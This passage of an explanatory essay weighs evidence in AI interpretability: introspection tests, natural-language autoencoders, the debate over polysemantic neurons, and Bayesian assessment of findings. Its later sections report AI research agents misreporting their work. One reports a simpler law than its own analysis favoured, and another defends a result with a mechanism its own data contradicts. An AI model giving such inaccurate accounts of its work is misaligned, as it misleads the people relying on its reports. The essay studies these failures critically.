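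These results count against the idea that a disturbance simply pushes the model towards "yes", but it could still work by switching off a habitual "no". That could also produce false reports about other things a model normally denies, such as having hands. This would fit what Lederman and Mahowald saw in Qwen, though Qwen and Gemma may not use the same circuit. The gates appeared with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

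A model may also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a model that denied that a concept had been injected earlier, even though its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the output. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6 percentage points more false positives. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts had been injected, so it had some access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering makes the model more likely to mention the injected concept anyway, and that the design does not clearly separate this effect from recognition.

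It is well established that some large models can report a disturbance in their activations with few or no false alarms on undisturbed trials. In the open models, bias explains part of the effect but probably not all of it. The evidence that models recognise what was injected is much weaker, and injection is so unnatural that the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model can report its ordinary states. Calling the result introspection without these qualifications would be an example of reading 2, in which people conclude more from a sound measurement than it shows. Lindsey includes most of the qualifications himself and describes the ability as "highly unreliable".

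### Descriptions that name a state without explaining it

Anthropic has since developed a method that describes activations in plain English without asking the model for a report. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short description, and the reconstructor turns that description back into an activation ĥ. Both are trained to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. At 70%, the average squared error is 30% of what it would be if every guess were the average activation.

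Anthropic's researchers used the method to re-examine the rhyming result. At the line break, the descriptions included an intention to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* an activation. Suppose a description reads "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second half could then be replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the score would change only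 as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

Some of Anthropic's own results support this. Its researchers deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Claims therefore help the reconstruction by being close to the subject as well as by being true. All the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although an objective that favoured truth should have reduced it.

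One objection is that the explanatory words do affect behaviour. In another experiment, editing a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" and steering the model with the difference changed its choices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that this connects the activation to the choice, but points out that the activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, all of which would respond to steering in the same way.

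The "mouse" experiment has the same limit. It supports the claim that information about the coming word is present at the line break and can affect the ending. The stronger claim, that Claude writes the line towards that word, still depends on the earlier experiments in which suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line. Similarly, when Claude reports an injected thought about bread and describes it as intrusive, correctly naming "bread" is not evidence that the rest of the description is accurate.

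Anthropic's researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking those themes by other methods. Such checks work for rhymes, because anyone can see how the line ends, but it is harder to check whether a model believes someone is testing it. The researchers made prompts more or less realistic and found that the descriptions changed as expected, but the descriptions would also have changed if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked.

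## Whether neurons with several meanings are a general property of networks or a fault of one model

The studies of Claude's rhymes relied on features from a second network because many researchers had given up on interpreting a model's own neurons. One reason was a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, this neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and as far as anyone could tell, it was not detecting anything cats and cars share.

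Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are common. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, as some seemed to. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. In the language model GPT-2, short explanations written by a larger model captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons (1.7%).

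### Three features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the explanation that much of the field adopted. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. Under superposition, it packs unrelated features into the same neurons, which causes little confusion if those features rarely occur together. The toy model is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

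where x lists the strengths of the features. W compresses x into a shorter list, Wᵀ expands that list again, and training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x.

With three features and only two hidden numbers, W can give the features directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying a direction by itself gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −0.5. If b is zero and each active feature has a strength of 1, the model does the following:

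| Active features | Before the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The alternative is to give two features a hidden number each and always guess the average for the third. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p. Packing all three has an average error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, and dropping one has an average error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, these come to about 0.004 and 0.048, so packing is far better. The errors are equal at p = 1/3, and dropping one is better when features are more common.

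In the packed version, the first hidden number responds to all three features, so it looks polysemantic. But superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons, while the other raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there was room for each feature to have its own neuron.

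If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do that.

### Meanings that depended on the dataset

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a theme. The apparent theme of the same BERT neuron changed depending on which dataset the sentences came from. For example, a neuron might seem to be about sport in one dataset and about dates in another.

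*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. The result is also a warning to anyone who now finds neurons easy to read, because a neuron may seem to have a single clear theme only because the text was chosen too narrowly.

### The case against InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company behind the Alzheimer's study, and helped discover one of the best-known examples of apparent superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He thinks InceptionV1's design caused its later layers to overflow, and weak tools made those layers look worse than they were.

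One of those tools generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, explains that InceptionV1's training data contained many cats and dogs, so these images tended to include whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. With a better version of the tool, Cammarata's team concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to flames and to the jets of water from a fireboat, and round things suppress it. These extra examples are good evidence, because we would have no reason to expect a neuron that arbitrarily mixed cats and cars to respond to fireboats.

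Cammarata had helped discover a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers had taken this to mean the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera.

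He also updated InceptionV1's architecture with newer techniques that help deep layers learn. He kept the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Almost none had been when researchers first studied the original. Both the architecture and the interpretability tools had improved, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Leiphone reports that the new tools alone made the original network considerably more readable.

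To explain the apparent polysemanticity that remains, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who looks for such a chain only after training can connect almost anything through loose associations. Recording each step as it happens during training provides better evidence.

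In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the two "poles" of each neuron, its positive and negative activations, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues don't yet understand another 2–4%. He warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. Automatic tools can overstate the number of jobs. For example, one tool listed unrelated jobs for a neuron about the Titanic, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

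### Goodfire's measurements

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published a more technical study, with Cammarata as one of the authors. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. They report three main results:

- **Few neurons matter at once.** Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
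- **Most neurons have one main function.** The researchers traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The analysis includes random directions as a baseline.
- **Short descriptions predict activity.** Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions could also replace a silenced neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage that could be undone.

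Of the three results, the evidence about modes bears most directly on superposition, because the other two are compatible with it. In the toy model, packing works best when features are rare, so a packed network could also have few strongly active neurons at a time. The description "cat faces and the fronts of cars" could predict a neuron's activity very well even if cat faces and car fronts had nothing in common. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They define a neuron by its function in the network rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike, so their results don't directly contradict older studies that judged the texts' similarity.

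inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement of sparsity on 23 open models. Instead of fixing the share of neurons to silence, the study measured how many a model must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
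|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons has one clear meaning, nobody can read them all for every token. Goodfire's 92.2% also leaves out a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though inneratom-ai has not checked this in Goodfire's model. None of these results shows whether individual neurons have one meaning or several.

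### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap did this work at Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to establish the superposition view. They looked at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

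They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This tests superposition more directly than Goodfire's description scores do. If a neuron stored both cats and cars, its fixed vector should usually push the output towards both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. The result depends on the "J-lens", the tool they used to interpret the vectors, because a neuron will seem to have only one contribution if the lens can't detect its second. The "John" example also shows how much depends on the definition of a concept, since the two Johns are different subjects but the same output word.

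Shone and Dunlap also revisited two other objections to studying neurons. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons even if none of them is an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. So neurons can be useful in practice, but a useful neuron may still have several meanings.

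### Replies from other researchers

Several researchers think the essay claims too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, includes three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports Nanda's objection that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. These replies mostly concern how much the essay has established and how much it matters, and they provide no new evidence that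 neurons contain arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate what models do in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that fit ordinary text may fail there, much as the themes of BERT's neurons changed between datasets.

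Anthropic researchers were still describing neurons as polysemantic shortly before the essay appeared. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. But their study was mainly about the residual stream, where features have to share a limited number of dimensions and can interfere with one another.

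Superposition may occur in the residual stream and not in neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues for this in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. She also cites a method that split a model's neuron layers into components and found fewer active components than neurons, so the network would not have needed superposition to fit them. The toy model above fits her view fairly well. Its two hidden numbers have no ReLU of their own, so they resemble the residual stream more than they resemble neurons.

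### Experiments that could separate the two views

Nobody doubts that the InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cats and cars, but it is still disputed whether networks generally pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. If they do, the early researchers made a discovery (reading 5). If Cammarata is right, those researchers generalised from a badly designed network and poor tools, and concluded more than their measurements showed (reading 2).

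Cammarata tried one experiment for which the two views seem to predict different results. According to Leiphone, he reduced a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were readable but less specific, and one of them replaced 10 detectors for curves at different angles. Superposition might have led one to expect neurons that each mixed several meanings. However, curves appear in most photographs, and the toy model predicts packing only for rare features. A better test would shrink a layer that represents rare things, such as particular breeds of dog or obscure facts.

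Researchers could also train the same network from several random starting points. Similar pairings should recur if cats and cars are paired because of a shared V shape, but if the pairing is arbitrary, other runs should usually pair cats with something else. Some pairings might recur even under superposition, because it favours features that seldom appear together, so researchers would need to compare recurring pairs with others that appear together just as rarely.

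The 90% estimate needs a null control. Researchers could create fake neurons by adding together the activations of two unrelated real ones, mix them with real neurons, and ask people or AI agents to identify each one's main job without knowing which are fake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why this check matters: methods including sparse autoencoders have produced plausible explanations even for random networks. If the judges found one main job for most of the fakes, the 90% would mean little. If they rejected nearly all the fakes but still accepted 90% of the real neurons, it would be hard to argue that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

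## How to weigh a finding against prior knowledge

The dispute over neurons is still open because most of the published evidence fits both views. A test result favours one reading of a finding over another only if it is more likely under one of them. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two readings A and B and a test result E, its odds form is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

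P(A | E) is the probability of A given E. The last fraction is the odds before the test, which express prior knowledge. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two readings predict the result. If both readings predict it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a well-chosen test. In a simulated world with altered physics, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. Either the balls swapped colours, or each collision turned red to blue and blue to red. Both explanations predict the same outcome whenever a red ball hits a blue one, so repeating that collision would have had a likelihood ratio of 1. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model exploring this world, made two red balls collide instead. They stayed red,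 as swapping predicts, which ruled out the alternative.

### Three tests of one finding

Suppose a method indicates that a diagnostic model relies on something doctors consider irrelevant. For four of the five readings of this finding, the table gives a starting probability and the chance that the finding would pass each of three tests if that reading were true. The numbers are illustrative.

| Reading | Starting probability | Editing the feature changes the output more than matched edits do | The finding holds at an independent site | An intervention in the world has the predicted effect |
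|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation error | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Real pattern, another cause | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Discovery | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

To update after a test, multiply each probability by the chance of passing and divide by the total. For the edit, discovery gets 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the total is 0.58, so its new probability is 0.045/0.58, or about 8%. If the finding passes all three tests, the probabilities change as follows:

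| Reading | Start | After the edit | After the new site | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation error | 40% | 7% | 8% | 2% |
| Shortcut | 40% | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| Real pattern, another cause | 15% | 23% | 45% | 13% |
| Discovery | 5% | 8% | 17% | 76% |

The edit nearly rules out an error in the explanation, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a discovery, because a model that uses a feature responds to edits in either case. The result at the new site is evidence against a shortcut, but it does little to distinguish a discovery from a pattern with another cause, because such a pattern may also hold at every hospital.

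The intervention affects the probability of discovery most. Its predicted effect is 16 times as likely if the finding is a discovery as under any other reading, so observing that effect multiplies the odds of discovery by 16. On its own, the intervention would raise the probability from 5% to 46%, while the other two tests together would raise it only to 17%. If the finding passed those two and then failed the intervention, the probability would fall to 4%. The result also depends on how well researchers run the intervention. If false findings passed it 20% of the time instead of 5%, the final probability would be 45% rather than 76%.

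If the probability of a discovery starts at 0.5% and the other readings stay in the same proportion to one another, passing all three tests raises it to only 24%. A second successful intervention, equally informative and independent of the first, would raise it to 83%. A starting value that low might suit the idea that asthma protects people with pneumonia, which contradicts a lot of medical evidence. It would have been too low for the link between the two knot invariants, because mathematicians had no evidence against such a link. The proof then made the starting value almost irrelevant, because a false statement can't have a correct proof.

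The calculation assumes that the tests are independent once we know which reading is true, so passing one doesn't make passing another more likely. Real tests often share a weakness, such as the possible blood-handling problem in both Oxford groups of the Alzheimer's study. When they do, a second result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

The tables leave out reading 2, in which people read more into a correct result than the method measures. More data can't settle this. Body mass index would get the same Shapley score of 0.4 at every hospital where the same correlations hold, and the score would still not mean that the model uses body mass index. The remedy is to check what the score measures, restate the claim to match, and only then ask how probable the claim is. Hu and colleagues put a similar check before all their other principles. For example, they note that the results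 of replacing a network's activations can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and score the effect.

### Doctors and data scientists reading explanations

A prior is useful only if people apply it to the right question. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend image classifiers for three tasks. One task was telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the other two involved butterflies. The researchers invented the explanations, which were heatmaps highlighting either a relevant or an irrelevant area. Each heatmap came with a faithfulness score, defined as the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation matched the model's output. The score was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

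Doctors rated models from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). When the explanation was faithful, they rated a model 1.81 points higher if the heatmap highlighted the relevant part of the lung than if it didn't. The gap was still 1.11 points when the explanation was unfaithful. Favoring the model in that case is a clear mistake, because a heatmap with a faithfulness of 0.05 shows almost nothing about the model, wherever it points. Faithfulness made a difference of 0.82 points when the heatmap looked right and 0.11 when it looked wrong, and neither difference passed the study's strict significance threshold.

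Students behaved much the same way after Han and colleagues taught them to tell male from female butterflies, so the bias seems to come from knowing the subject rather than from medical training. The researchers also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons supporting this was significant, and the students barely responded to faithfulness on the X-rays.

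Data scientists can make the opposite mistake and accept whatever a tool shows them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted several faults, then gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data. For a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as someone might when filling in missing values, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about this. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another was fully reassured after further tests on the data matched what the tool showed. But because the fault was in the data, those tests would have matched whether or not the jump was real.

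Caruana, who led the pneumonia study, was one of the researchers. Six of the 11 participants used the same general kind of readable model. Even a graph that describes a model perfectly doesn't help if the reader invents a reason for whatever it shows.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues showed some participants explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, yet they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. People with more machine-learning experience were more sceptical, but the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). Better charts may help a little. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that marking the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension and made viewers slightly more likely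 to perceive bias and slightly less trusting.

These results suggest checking that an explanation is faithful to the model before any specialist sees it. It would also help if specialists wrote down beforehand what they expect and what would change their minds, since someone who has predicted a smooth curve will find it harder to explain away a jump at age 38.

### AI agents and altered laws of physics

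Language models that carry out research have strong priors from training. Researchers can test how these models handle conflicting evidence by changing the laws of a simulated world. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 20 classical scientific laws with altered versions. In one test, the models had to find the formula from four observations. Nine models recovered the exact original formula in 18% to 67% of runs, but none ever recovered an altered one.

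Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar priors may keep the models from accepting altered laws. Another possibility is that four observations are too few to work out an unfamiliar formula, whereas a model can recall a familiar one. When the researchers supplied both formulas and asked which one held, GPT-6 Astra correctly chose the altered law in 88% of runs, and two other OpenAI models did so in at least 95%. The strongest models therefore can give up a familiar law, at least when someone shows them the alternative. (The weakest model managed 2%.)

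Bayes' rule has the same limitation, because it can only compare explanations that someone has thought of. While researchers argued over whether networks multiply permutations using matrices or cosets, nobody had yet thought of a third account that explained more.

Sometimes an agent finds the alternative and rejects it. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, describes a simulation in which drag grew with speed to the power 1.6, so doubling the speed roughly tripled the drag. One agent's analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. Its law still passed the prediction tests, as did the laws from the other four runs with altered drag, but only one of the five runs recovered the right law. In the runs with altered gravity, four of five found the altered exponent, but only one predicted the orbits accurately enough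 to pass.

Linear drag may have been a reasonable choice if the data barely favoured the alternative, since a strong prior should outweigh weak evidence. Chauhan can't yet say how much familiarity matters, because only two of the planned 30 comparison runs with ordinary laws were complete. The study does show that predicting accurately and finding the right mechanism need separate tests. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the same separation in 22 simulated worlds, where the best of 11 models passed about half even though the instructions warned that the physics might be unfamiliar. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also found that a law can fit the data well without being scientifically valid.

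An agent can also reject a false prior and then make a false claim itself. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked agents to distinguish two kinds of particle by when their light reached a simulated detector. Five agents received a false statement about which kind produced the sharper early burst, and all five rejected it because their data showed the reverse. One of them then defended its measure by claiming that the geometry of a muon's path spread the light over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave a total spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at the nearest distance. In seven of the study's 28 runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but explained it with a mechanism that the data contradicted.

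Eulig proposes testing the stated mechanism by using it to make a prediction about a setting that the agent did not use as evidence. This check takes little effort and exposed four of the seven cases. Exposing the other three required a comparison with a measure already known to work. Eulig designed the checks after seeing the runs, and a mechanism that passes may still be wrong.

People seem to share the general habits behind such failures. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that in 68% of their records agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 26% they revised a belief after contrary evidence. The three models tested are now old, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also labelled the records. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gave 11 models a classic psychology task, in which the player guesses a hidden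 rule by proposing sets of three numbers. The models tended to propose sets that fitted their current guess. Instructions to counter this habit raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

### Which claim the evidence supports

People often draw several claims from one interpretability result, and each claim needs its own probability. Hu and colleagues use similar problems in neuroscience to offer five principles that help separate these claims. The table restates each principle as a claim and lists the evidence it needs.

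| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Why weaker evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| This neuron, feature or circuit is the right thing to study | Checks of larger and smaller units | In the prefrontal cortex, groups of neurons carry information about a task even without the neurons that respond selectively to it |
| The network uses this information | Changing the information changes later steps as expected | Many areas of the human visual system encode an object's category, but only some of them predict how people classify it |
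| This part performs this operation | An intervention for which rival roles predict different effects | Suddenly silencing one brain area stops a zebra finch singing, but after permanent damage there the song recovers |
| The parts work together in this way | Interventions on several parts, alone and together | Activity in a mouse's motor-planning area recovers after researchers silence one side of the brain, but not in time after they silence both |
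| The mechanism is general | The same result across training runs, models or tasks | Sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points find different features, although the features span similar spaces |

Ablation can mislead about what a component does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain area also disturbs the areas that receive its signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates the silenced area's role. In a neural network, ablation can instead understate a component's role, because backup routes can compensate for its loss.

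Doubt accumulates down the table. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones above it, is only about 33% sure of all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Researchers may therefore have good reason to say that a network uses some information but little reason to say that networks in general do. Even the last row is only about networks, not patients or knots. Hu and colleagues support the principles with examples from the history of neuroscience but do not test whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes.

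### The cost of each error

Researchers can publish a false finding or discard a true one, and deleting a correct term from a medical model is one way to do the latter. Let p be the probability that the finding is true, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and M the cost of discarding it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)F < pM, which means

p > F / (F + M).

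If accepting a false finding is as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold for acceptance is a 50% probability that the finding is true, and the finding in the worked example passes at 76%. If accepting a false finding is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% and the finding fails. The pneumonia project used the same reasoning for patients. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, it made sense to label a patient low-risk only if the chance of death was below 1/31, or about 3%.

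The threshold also depends on what accepting the finding involves. Running one more quick test may be worthwhile if the finding has a 5% chance of being true, and publishing it as a clearly labelled hypothesis may be worthwhile at 17%. Changing how doctors treat patients requires a much higher probability. The first knot conjecture was false, but it did little harm because the team tried to disprove it before anyone relied on it.

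Stricter rules reduce one error and increase the other. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 surprising findings like the one in the worked example, of which 50 are discoveries. On average, they would get these results:

| Tests a finding must pass | Discoveries accepted | Discoveries lost | False findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and new site | 40.5 | 9.5 | 200 |
| Edit, new site and intervention | 32.4 | 17.6 | 10 |
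| The same, plus a second independent intervention | 25.9 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

Requiring the second intervention prevents 9.5 false findings and loses another 6.5 discoveries. Leaving aside the resources the experiments use, the requirement is worthwhile unless losing a discovery is more than about one and a half times as bad as accepting a false finding.

Better experiments can reduce the risk of both missing a real effect and accepting a false one. Yang and colleagues measured both errors in 12 models that explored simulated worlds without knowing that the physics might be altered. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law, with adequate evidence, in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. In a world with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without enough support. The same 11 models wrote all 13,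 although GPT-6 Astra produced only three reports on that world. In one case, a model decided that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it, but the ball was already moving before each push.

People are more likely to notice a false finding that was published than a real one that was deleted from a model. Other teams may try to repeat a published result, but once a developer has removed chest pain from a risk model, nobody using the model will see that anything is missing. Developers can make such mistakes easier to correct by keeping the original curve, recording why they changed it, and stating what evidence would convince them to restore it.
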